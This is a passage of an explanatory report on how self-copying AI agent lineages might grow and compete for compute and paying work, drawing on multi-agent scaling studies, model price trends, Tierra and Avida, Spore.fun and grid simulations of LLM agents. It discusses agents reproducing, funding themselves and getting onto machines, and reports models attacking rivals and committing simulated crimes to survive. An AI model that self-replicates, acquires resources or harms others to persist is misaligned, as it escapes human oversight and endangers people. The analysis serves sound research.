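Large groups in that test had far more compute than small ones. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) instead gave teams and single agents roughly equal budgets, so a team's members shared the turns that a single agent had to itself. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, in teams of up to four agents. Some teams had a lead agent, some discussed the task as equals, and some did both. In others, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers.

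| Task | Success of a single agent | Success of the best kind of team | Change, best kind of team | Change, worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% | +57% |
| web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% | −35% |
| office work with many tools | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% | −11% |
| command-line jobs | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% | −19% |
| fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% | −15% |
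| planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% | −70% |

Averaged over all tasks and teams, the change was −0.3%. Teams did well on financial analysis because it divides into independent parts, such as company filings, news and operations. Making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. When a team did this, one member looked up a recipe that a single agent finds at once, another checked an inventory that everyone could see, and only the third did something necessary.

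Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to hurt once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. The evidence for this rule is weaker than for the point about dividing the work. Single agents did about equally well on financial analysis and command-line jobs, both below 45%, yet teams gained 81% on financial analysis and almost nothing on command-line jobs. The full 20-term statistical model explained only 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it.

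Other tests found that extra copies soon run out of useful work. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), quality stayed at about 0.95 out of 1 as teams grew from 8 agents to 64, and at about 0.96 from 64 to 256. At 256, about 45% of the agents chose to do nothing. The tasks left little room for improvement, so this result doesn't rule out gains on harder ones. In *MonoScale* (2026), accuracy on difficult exam questions rose from 19.9% to 23.4% when the pool of agents doubled from 10 to 20. But a controller had to choose which agents to use, and according to the paper, descriptions of hundreds of agents would probably not fit in the text the controller can consider at once.

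One agent may be enough even where a team does well. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent with a library of skills can perform nearly as well as a team while using far fewer tokens.

### One agent per task

If each tenfold increase in agents adds the same gain, agents usually achieve more working on separate tasks than working together on one. On pandoc, a tenfold increase raised the score by about 7 percentage points on average. The next table applies that rate to three hypothetical kinds of task, treating the score as a chance of success, and shows how many successes 1,000 agents would produce.

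| Agents on each task | One agent succeeds 34% of the time | One agent succeeds 1% of the time | One agent never succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 181 | 16 | 11 |
| 3 | 124 | 14 | 11 |
| 10 | 41 | 8 | 7 |
| 100 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

When returns follow this pattern, the best group never has more than three agents, even on tasks that a single agent always fails. A lineage would earn more by sending most of its copies to different customers.

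There are three exceptions. The first is when tasks are scarce, because an agent that doesn't join a group would then have nothing to do. The second is when a customer pays only for work that meets some standard. If a customer wanted a version of pandoc that passed half the tests, 128 agents working alone would earn nothing, while a group of 128 would just qualify. The third is when a success benefits every member, as in Crawley and Tanaka's model, where one joint success lets the whole group start new copies.

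### What a better model adds

In Kim and colleagues' data, a model that scored one standard deviation higher on a general capability index succeeded about 13 percentage points more often, with the other measured factors held constant. The number of agents had no reliable effect of its own, but this was a narrow test because the limit was four agents.

Extra copies can't make up for a weak model if they all fail in the same places. If each agent on pandoc had an independent 34% chance of passing a given test, and the group always kept the version that passed, five agents would pass 87% of the tests. The actual group of 1,024 agents passed 55%. The comparison is loose, because the tests were hidden and the agents were building one program together, but the copies evidently shared many of the same failures.

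Adding agents may not help small models at all. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that models with 7 or 8 billion parameters consistently did worse with more agents. Models with about 70 billion did better, but their accuracy on reasoning tasks also fell sharply once teams grew past their best size. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* suggests that models below some number of parameters are probably too small to be good general agents, however they are trained. Small models trained to imitate larger ones also seem more brittle, and their benchmark scores tend to overstate their ability.

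Someone also has to find the good attempt among the bad ones. In *AgentFugue* (2026), copies of the same agent shared what they found while searching the web for answers. The quality of each agent's work stopped improving at about five copies. The team's selection rule took the most confident answer, which was sometimes wrong even when another copy had found the right one. Better selection would have raised the score without more agents.

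Checking can also limit the pace of work. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a system that ran over a thousand agent sessions at once, with agents' proposals waiting for graphics chips to evaluate them. About five requests were waiting for each chip, yet the chips were only about 13% busy, because each request also reserved its chip during slow preparation. After a restart that moved this preparation elsewhere and included several other changes, the system evaluated 3.6 times as many proposals an hour on the same chips. More agents would probably just have lengthened the queue, although the developers have not tested this by varying the number of agents.

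### The falling price of a fixed level

A copy that meets a fixed standard of capability costs less each year, while a copy of the best available model costs more. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured both trends from April 2024 to November 2025 in *The Price of Progress*. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest market price, then estimated how the cost of reaching a given score changed over time.

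The cost of reaching a given score on science and mathematics tests fell about 5- to 10-fold a year. The estimate for software engineering was 4.7-fold, but it rests on 13 data points, and its uncertainty range runs from a price increase to a 32-fold fall. These figures cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Across all models, costs fell more slowly.

Over the same period, the cost of running the top-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and produced longer reasoning. If both trends held for a year, a budget that now buys 1,000 runs at a fixed standard would buy 5,000 to 10,000, while a budget that now buys 1,000 runs of the top-scoring model would buy about 56 to 333 runs of next year's top-scoring model.

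Costs fell fastest for high scores. On the science test, the cost of the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year and that of the lowest range only 1.7-fold. In the example of limited paying work, a success cost $0.50 from the cheap agent and $0.89 from the capable one. If their prices fell at those two rates for a year, a success would cost about $0.29 from the cheap agent and $0.03 from the capable one. Few tasks are likely to show so large a gap, but a capable agent can clearly go from being the more expensive option to the cheaper one within a year.

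A lineage that carries its own model usually has to use an open-weight model, one that anyone can download. Gundlach and colleagues cite 2024 estimates by Epoch AI that put these models between a few months and a year behind the best closed ones. In their own comparison, as of November 2025, open models offered most of the best deals at low and moderate cost, while closed models had the lowest error rates. So agents that run their own models have little disadvantage on tasks that year-old models can do, but a low price doesn't help them on tasks that only the newest models can do.

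### The price of a completed task

The price per token can fall without making tasks any cheaper. If a new model costs 40% less per token but uses two thirds more tokens on a task, the task costs the same.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compares 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token of any one model fell only about 7% a year. Adjusted for the rising capability of the models on sale, the price fell about 40% a year, though the estimate ranges from 29% to 59% depending on how Zhu treats benchmark errors. The fall came in steps when new models appeared, and Zhu found no further fall between January and July 2026.

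For the price per completed task, Zhu could not establish any fall after adjusting for quality. This is not evidence that the price stayed level. Zhu had token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and had to apply them to earlier months. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman had used to estimate that the cost of completing tasks fell about 13-fold a year from 2023. (Epoch AI published the 13-fold figure in its newsletter in September 2026.)

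The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. The 5- to 13-fold falls are for the cheapest model that meets a standard, while Zhu's figures cover all models on sale. The first kind is closer to what an agent would see if it could switch to the cheapest adequate model. An agent that always uses the same model would see prices fall about 7% a year. Lineages that pass on a habit of switching should therefore gain steadily on those that don't. Zhu's figures are also list prices, and large customers may get discounts that a small, anonymous agent can't.

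### How many agents could the chips run?

The earlier estimate of 7.5 million copies gave each copy two H100 chips, and letting copies share chips raises the number considerably. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated that OpenAI alone had enough compute for tens of millions of digital workers, though only on the narrow set of tasks its models could do at the time. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported, in an article on whether there will be work for AI agents, that the current build-up of compute could support more agents than the over 160 million workers in the United States.

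Agents that rent their models might run short of paying work before chips become scarce. In Denain and colleagues' article, Epoch AI estimates that an hour's worth of debugging costs $50 to $100 when a software engineer does it and $1 to $10 when GPT-5 does. If 100 million agents each did one such hour of work every hour at the lowest cost, $1, then by a rough calculation customers would have to spend about $880 billion a year for the agents to break even.

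Agents that run their own models have a lower carrying capacity unless several agents share a model, because a copy alone on its machine leaves much of the hardware idle.

### Which way the evidence leans

If the limit is compute bought at a market price, the evidence slightly favours single copies of fairly capable models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that on the longest tasks frontier models can complete half the time, they cost about 3% of what a person would, and that this share has not risen as the tasks have grown longer. If customers paid in proportion to the cost of a person, agents doing short and long tasks would have about the same break-even compute price. Agents that can do the longer tasks would have fewer competitors, so they could probably keep their prices up for longer, though how much longer is unknown without data on earnings.

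When paying work is scarce, the evidence favours more capable agents wherever people have to check the results. Suppose a person would charge $100 for a task, an agent's attempt costs 3% of that in compute, and an expert takes six minutes to check it, which costs $10. If the agent succeeds half the time, each success costs $26, most of it for checking. A model that succeeded 90% of the time would cost less per success even if each attempt used $13 of compute, more than four times as much. Where a program can check results for almost nothing, the cheaper model has the lower cost per success, provided it can do the task at all. The newest models may still be a poor choice because their costs have been rising so fast, and a model a few months older could have the lowest cost per accepted result.

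The evidence is weakest on competition for places to run, because these studies did not have agents compete for machines. Zhan and colleagues' results suggest that many copies would finish searching for a way in first, which gives them an advantage when free machines go to whoever arrives first. Small models also fit on more machines. But copies of a 7-billion-parameter model might be too weak to get into many of them, and the measurements so far suggest that working together wouldn't help.

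A direct test of the two strategies would give the same budget to many cheap copies and to a few expensive ones, let them compete for the same customers, and record what each group earned after costs. Kim and colleagues held compute roughly equal, but each of their main comparisons was between a team and a single agent using the same model, so they did not test whether the money would have been better spent on a different model.

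## What has happened when self-copying programs competed for limited resources?

The closest observed cases are computer programs that copied themselves while competing for memory, processor time, energy or money. Inherited differences clearly decided which programs spread in two older systems, Tierra and Avida, and in a 2026 system whose programs run on a limited supply of energy. There is much less evidence from agents built on language models. Spore.fun, an experiment in which such agents had to attract money before they could reproduce, produced 13 offspring and then stalled. In a simulation, language-model agents gathered energy and multiplied, but they passed on no known differences that natural selection could act on.

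| System | What was scarce | How programs died | What copies inherited | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | memory, processor time | the system deleted old and faulty programs when memory filled up | the parent's code, with errors | selection for short or long programs, depending on the settings, and for parasites |
| Avida | places on a grid, processor time | newborns overwrote their neighbours | the parent's code, with errors | selection for programs that earned extra processor time |
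| Energy-limited programs | energy | other programs overwrote them | all or part of another program's code | selection for copiers that seldom stole energy |
| Spore.fun | buyers' money and attention | agents shut down if they missed a target | the parent's settings, with random changes | brief growth, then decline |
| Simulated energy gatherers | energy | agents ran out of energy | the same model and instructions | growth only |

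### Tierra and its parasites

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), Thomas Ray, a biologist then at the University of Delaware, described Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory held 60,000 instructions. He used a simulated machine partly so that nothing that evolved in it could run on a real one. He started each run with a single 80-instruction program that only copied itself, taking about 800 steps of processor time per copy.

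All the programs took turns on one processor, so every new program slowed the rest. The population therefore grew linearly rather than exponentially, by about one program every 800 steps. After about 400,000 steps, there were about 375 programs and the memory was 80% full.

At that point, a part of the system that Ray called the reaper began deleting programs to make room for new ones. New programs joined the bottom of a queue, and the reaper deleted whichever program was at the top. An error moved a program up the queue, so faulty programs tended to be deleted sooner. Once the memory was full, most programs copied themselves only once before they were deleted, which is what a steady population requires.

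Copies inherited the parent's code with occasional mistakes. The system flipped one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly 3–8% of the original program's copies contained an error. It also made rarer random changes anywhere in memory.

In each round, a program received a number of steps proportional to its length raised to some power, and Ray could favor short or long programs by changing that power. The table shows how many rounds a program needs to copy itself if copying takes ten steps per instruction and a program of 80 instructions receives 20 steps a round. The first figure is close to that for Ray's original program, and the second is invented.

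| Length of program | Steps per copy | Rounds per copy, power 0 | Rounds per copy, power 1 | Rounds per copy, power 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 400 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| 80 | 800 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 160 | 1,600 | 80 | 40 | 20 |

At a power of 0, every program gets the same number of steps, so the shortest copies itself fastest. At a power of 1, length makes no difference. Above 1, longer programs have the advantage. The larger agent in the earlier market example had to meet the same condition.

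Small parasites proliferated when the setting favoured short programs. When it favoured long ones, programs usually grew to several hundred instructions, and in one run they passed 23,000.

With the power set to 1, programs of 80-odd instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps. Programs of about 400 to 800 instructions then took over within one or two million steps. Since this setting did not favor longer programs, they presumably had some other advantage.

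Two populations died out after programs of about 700 to 1,400 instructions became the most common. Ray suspected that programs this long could no longer copy themselves accurately. At his error rates, between a third and two thirds of the copies of a 1,000-instruction program would contain a mistake, which supports his explanation.

The reaper made room in memory by deleting whichever program was at the top of the queue. Using little memory therefore protected a program's rivals from deletion as much as it protected the program itself, so scarce memory did not directly favour short programs. Masel makes a similar argument about land.

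Parasites arose by accident within the first few million steps. The original program marked the start of its copying routine and its own end with short patterns of instructions. A single flipped bit could turn the copying-routine marker into the end marker. A program with this error measured its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, so its offspring lacked the copying routine.

The 45-instruction program could not copy itself alone. Ray's system let programs run each other's code but not overwrite it, so the program used a neighbour's copying routine. Because it was shorter than the neighbour, it needed less processor time per copy. The neighbour lost nothing directly, but it now had a faster competitor.

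The parasites' success depended on how many hosts were nearby. When hosts became scarce, most parasites couldn't find a copying routine within reach. Their failed attempts counted as errors, so they moved up the reaper's queue and died, and the hosts recovered. With mutation switched off, the two populations rose and fell in cycles like those of predators and prey.

Some programs of 79 instructions then evolved resistance to the parasites, and a parasite of 51 instructions evolved that got around it. Other programs took over the processor time of any parasite that tried to use them, which drove the parasites extinct. The descendants of these programs shrank to 61 instructions by relying on neighbours of the same kind, and a cheat of 27 instructions then exploited that cooperation.

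Ray's experiments without mutation provide the clearest evidence of selection. In one, a program that needed about 40% more steps per copy disappeared within a million steps when it competed with an efficient one. In another, 20 kinds of host of different lengths competed under a setting that favoured short programs. After 30 million steps, only the eight shortest remained. When he repeated the test with one kind of parasite added, 16 kinds remained, including the parasite. So a parasite can keep the strongest competitors from taking over completely.

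### Avida and paid work

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida at the California Institute of Technology in 1993. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, its main innovation was that programs could earn extra processor time by completing calculations.

In a typical experiment, programs live on a grid of 60 by 60 cells that each hold at most one program, so the population can never exceed 3,600. *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* explains that each newborn goes into one of the eight cells around its parent and destroys any program already there. A program also dies if it goes too long without reproducing. In *Different evolutionary paths to complexity for small and large populations* (2016), the limit was 20 times the number of instructions in the program's code.

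In Avida, unlike in Tierra, the supply of processor time grows with the population. *Evolution of Biological Complexity* describes a set-up in which programs execute an average of 30 instructions each per unit of time. A program that completes calculations gets a larger share, and the others get less.

This allows long programs to win if their extra instructions earn enough. For example, suppose that a program of 20 instructions needs 200 steps to copy itself and one of 100 instructions needs 1,000. With equal processor time, the short program copies itself five times as fast. If the long program's calculations earn it eight times the processor time, it copies itself 1.6 times as fast as the short one. (The figures are invented.)

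*Selective pressures on genomes in molecular evolution* reports a test of whether rewarding calculations with extra processor time causes programs to evolve code beyond what copying requires. Populations started from the same 20-instruction ancestor and grew to 3,600 programs. In some populations, no calculation was rewarded, and no useful code evolved beyond what copying required. In others, 10 calculations were rewarded, and different populations evolved the ability to perform different combinations of them. A third set had 78 rewarded calculations. Because the researchers changed only the rewards between otherwise similar populations, this is strong evidence that the rewards favoured the additional code.

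*Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life* describes a version of Avida in which each calculation uses up its own resource, so the reward for it can run out. A program gets less reward for a calculation that many others perform, and a program with a less common skill can do better. Several types could persist this way, like agents that specialise in different kinds of paying work.

Avida can also have parasites. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, a parasite infects a host by performing the same calculation the host uses to take up resources, and it takes a share of the host's processor time. The calculations that help a program reproduce therefore also expose it to parasites.

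### Newborns that always find room

Crowding in Avida kills resident programs. Programs with similar neighbours have about the same chance of losing their cells, so a program's success depends mainly on how fast it copies itself. In the nest-box model, crowding kills newborns instead, which favours long life.

In an invented example, one type of program makes two copies a day and another makes one. While the grid is nearly empty, the first type grows by 2 per program per day and the second by 1. Once the grid is full and each type holds half the cells, the average program makes 1.5 copies a day, so the death rate is also 1.5 per program per day. The first type then grows by 0.5 and the second shrinks by 0.5. The gap between their growth rates is 1 in both cases, so crowding doesn't change which type wins.

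The same is broadly true of Tierra, apart from its parasites, because the reaper deletes old programs of any type to make room for newborns. Both systems therefore show natural selection in a crowded population but not density-dependent selection. They fit Mallet's suspicion that crowding seldom changes which type wins, but only because their designers made newborns displace residents.

This limits how well Tierra and Avida apply to AI agents. A new agent would not normally delete a running one to get its machine, so the nest-box model is probably a better guide to agents that compete for machines.

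### Programs that pay for every step

Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026), in *Tapes Together Strong*, built a system in which programs use one unit of energy for each step they take. It holds 16,384 programs of 32 bytes each, which start as random data. In each round, every program receives 24 units of energy and is paired with another. The program with more energy is more likely to take the next step.

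There is no built-in command for copying. A program reproduces only if its code happens to write itself over its partner, destroying all or part of the partner. Self-copying programs eventually emerge from the random data, and an efficient one needs just 11 bytes. A program with no energy left can't act, but it stays in the population until another overwrites it.

Programs can also steal energy. The thief gains only 80% of what its victim loses, and the rest disappears. The next table uses the researchers' formula to show how much energy a program gains in one round if copying uses 11 units and a thief takes 10 (an invented amount).

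| | Partner doesn't steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program doesn't steal | +13 | +3 |
| Program steals | +21 | +11 |

A program gains more by stealing than by not stealing, whatever its partner does, but two programs that steal from each other end up with less than two that don't. In simple models, programs that steal usually take over when programs meet at random and have no memory of past encounters. Stealing stayed rare in the main experiments here.

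Jha and colleagues attribute this to the link between energy and speed. Thieves drain the energy their pair needs to run, so they can run out before they finish copying themselves. Programs that don't steal build up reserves over many rounds. These reserves make them faster in later meetings, so they can sometimes overwrite a thief before it finishes.

To test whether thieves were rare only because mutation destroyed their code, the researchers switched mutation off and started with 1% of the population as working copiers and 1% carrying the instruction to steal. Thieves remained a minority. The researchers also varied the share of stolen energy that thieves received, from 25% to 95%. The average proportion of thieves stayed between 17% and 21%, so the energy lost in stealing did not fully explain why thieves were a minority.

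In that test, thieves made up 31% of programs when each theft took 16 units, 8% when it took 24 and 30% when it took 64. The reported explanation is that large thefts failed because they starved both partners, but in that case the proportion should have kept falling as thefts grew. Selection limited stealing, but starvation probably explains only part of the pattern.

In a simpler model without machine code, the outcome depended on the order of events. Thieves took over if energy after a theft determined which program reproduced, but programs that didn't steal took over if energy before the theft determined it. When the order itself could evolve, the programs that didn't steal won if mutual stealing drained energy or left it unchanged.

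Scarcity also affected whether programs did useful work. In another experiment, programs received free energy only when their reserves fell below a threshold, and could earn more by solving small addition problems. They solved fewer problems when the threshold was higher. A program could do well by only copying itself when free energy was plentiful, but programs that could also solve problems spread when it was scarce.

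This result supports the idea that a shortage can favour more capable types, at least when the shortage is of income that the capable type can earn. However, Jha and colleagues kept the population at 16,384 and varied the energy available to each program, so the experiment doesn't show what crowding alone would do.

When some places received more energy than others, programs remained simple and short of energy if they met partners from anywhere. If they met only their neighbours, efficient copiers evolved in the richer areas and later spread to the poorer ones.

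### Spore.fun, where agents had to raise money

Artificial-life researchers were trying to build programs that pay their own running costs before language-model agents were common. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes a self-copying program that ran in 2022 on a blockchain (a shared public ledger that can also run programs). The blockchain was a test network, where the currency has no real value.

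Spore.fun used real money. Marvin Tong and the Phala Network, a secure computing company, launched it in December 2024. Hu and Rong (2025) studied it in *Spore in the Wild*, using the agents' posts on X, blockchain records and two interviews with developers.

Each agent in Spore.fun was a language model with its own memory, social media account and cryptocurrency wallet. At birth it issued a cryptocurrency token, which it then promoted on X. It had to pay for its computing from its own funds. If the total value of its tokens reached $500,000, it could produce offspring. If that didn't happen within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent had to shut itself down.

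Offspring inherited their parent's settings file with random changes, for example to how often the agent posted or how it worded its prompts, so heritable differences were possible.

The original agent had 2 offspring, which had 6 between them. Those 6 had 4, and those 4 had 1. The average number of offspring per agent in each generation therefore rose from 2 to 3, then fell to two thirds, a quarter and zero. On 18 May 2025, only the original agent was still running. Its tokens had a nominal value of $1.1 million, but its wallet held about $114,000.

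The population shrank once agents stopped replacing themselves, but it is hard to tell whether crowding was responsible. Agents competing for the same buyers might have made it harder for one another to reach $500,000. But the market for such tokens also cooled, which would have hurt each agent regardless of how many there were. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to compare launches with different numbers of agents under similar market conditions.

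Other traders also threatened the agents by using automated programs to buy up a newborn agent's tokens as soon as it issued them, which left little for ordinary buyers. According to Hu and Rong, this wiped out "Generation 1", though that can't include the original agent, which survived. The developers then changed how offspring launched their tokens, and later changed it again. Hu and Rong compare this to an arms race between predators and prey, although people wrote the agents' defences.

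The developers could also shut down any agent, and X limited how often agents could post and required a phone number for some accounts. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) adds that holders of a parent agent's tokens voted on proposals about the characteristics and purpose of its offspring, so to that extent people were choosing traits, as a breeder does.

The first two offspring, Adam and Eve, started with identical code, but Adam rejected a proposal that people should help design the agents' offspring, while Eve welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to chance and to the agents' different memories of what people had said to them, not to deliberate choice.

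Tong then wrote separate rules for their descendants. Adam's would launch quickly without protection from hostile traders, and Tong expected many to die and a few to succeed spectacularly. Eve's would have more protection, limits on individual contributions and money set aside for running costs. This resembles the contrast between r-selection and K-selection, but Tong wrote the rules himself, and the families were too short-lived to show which approach worked better.

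*Conversable Complexity* (2026) notes that selection pressure in Spore.fun comes from markets, online attention and interactions with people and other agents, not from a predefined test. But Hu and Rong do not link any inherited setting to an agent's success, and 13 offspring would be too few to show such a link reliably. They report that early buying was so fast that public attention could matter more than the agents' rules. So Spore.fun shows that agents could raise money and reproduce for a few generations, but not that natural selection improved them.

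It is also weak evidence about agents that earn money by working. Buyers of the tokens were mostly speculating, so demand could disappear even if the agents performed as well as before.

### Language-model agents on a grid

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested language-model agents on a simulated grid of 30 by 30 squares. An agent used 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay put and 150 to reproduce. Each energy source provided 50 units, and an agent that ran out of energy died. The instructions explained these rules but gave the agents no goal.

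In a version with plentiful energy and no fighting, the population grew exponentially for 200 steps and few agents died. The researchers ran this test only with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, because running so many agents became too expensive. The practical limit was therefore the researchers' budget, and the agents did not have to pay for their own model use.

Most agents reproduced soon after they had the 150 units required, while some built up much larger reserves first. Masumori and Ikegami compare these differences to the reproductive strategies of animals. However, all the agents started from the same instructions, and they describe no way for a parent to pass on its habit of reproducing early or late. The differences could have come from chance and circumstances, and without heritable variation the experiment shows growth but not selection.

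In longer runs of 1,000 steps, agents could reproduce only when there were fewer than 60 of them. As in the nest-box model, such a limit would favour inherited traits that prolong life. But the researchers report the results separately for each model, so different models did not compete for the 60 places.

The researchers also put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no way to find more. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, but in only 17% when its instructions included a sentence saying that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4.1 never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that there were only six trials of each kind. The trials show that behaviour under scarcity can depend on the model and on the wording of its instructions, but there were too few to measure how often each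 behaviour occurs.

A larger simulation in 2026 also found sharp differences between models. Euronews (2026) reported that agents had to earn energy, and died if they ran out or if a council of agents voted against them. All the xAI Grok 4.1 agents died after four days, and committed 183 simulated crimes in that time. The OpenAI GPT-5-mini agents committed only two crimes but died within seven days because, as Fortune (2026) put it, they "forgot to prioritize their own survival". Google's Gemini 3 Flash agents committed 683 crimes over the 15-day run.

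If agents passed their choice of model to their offspring, such differences could affect which lineages spread. The 2026 simulation included a world with several models, but the measures Euronews lists (crimes, deaths, votes and blog posts) don't include births. To test for selection, researchers would have to let agents with different models reproduce in the same world, then count each model's descendants over many generations.
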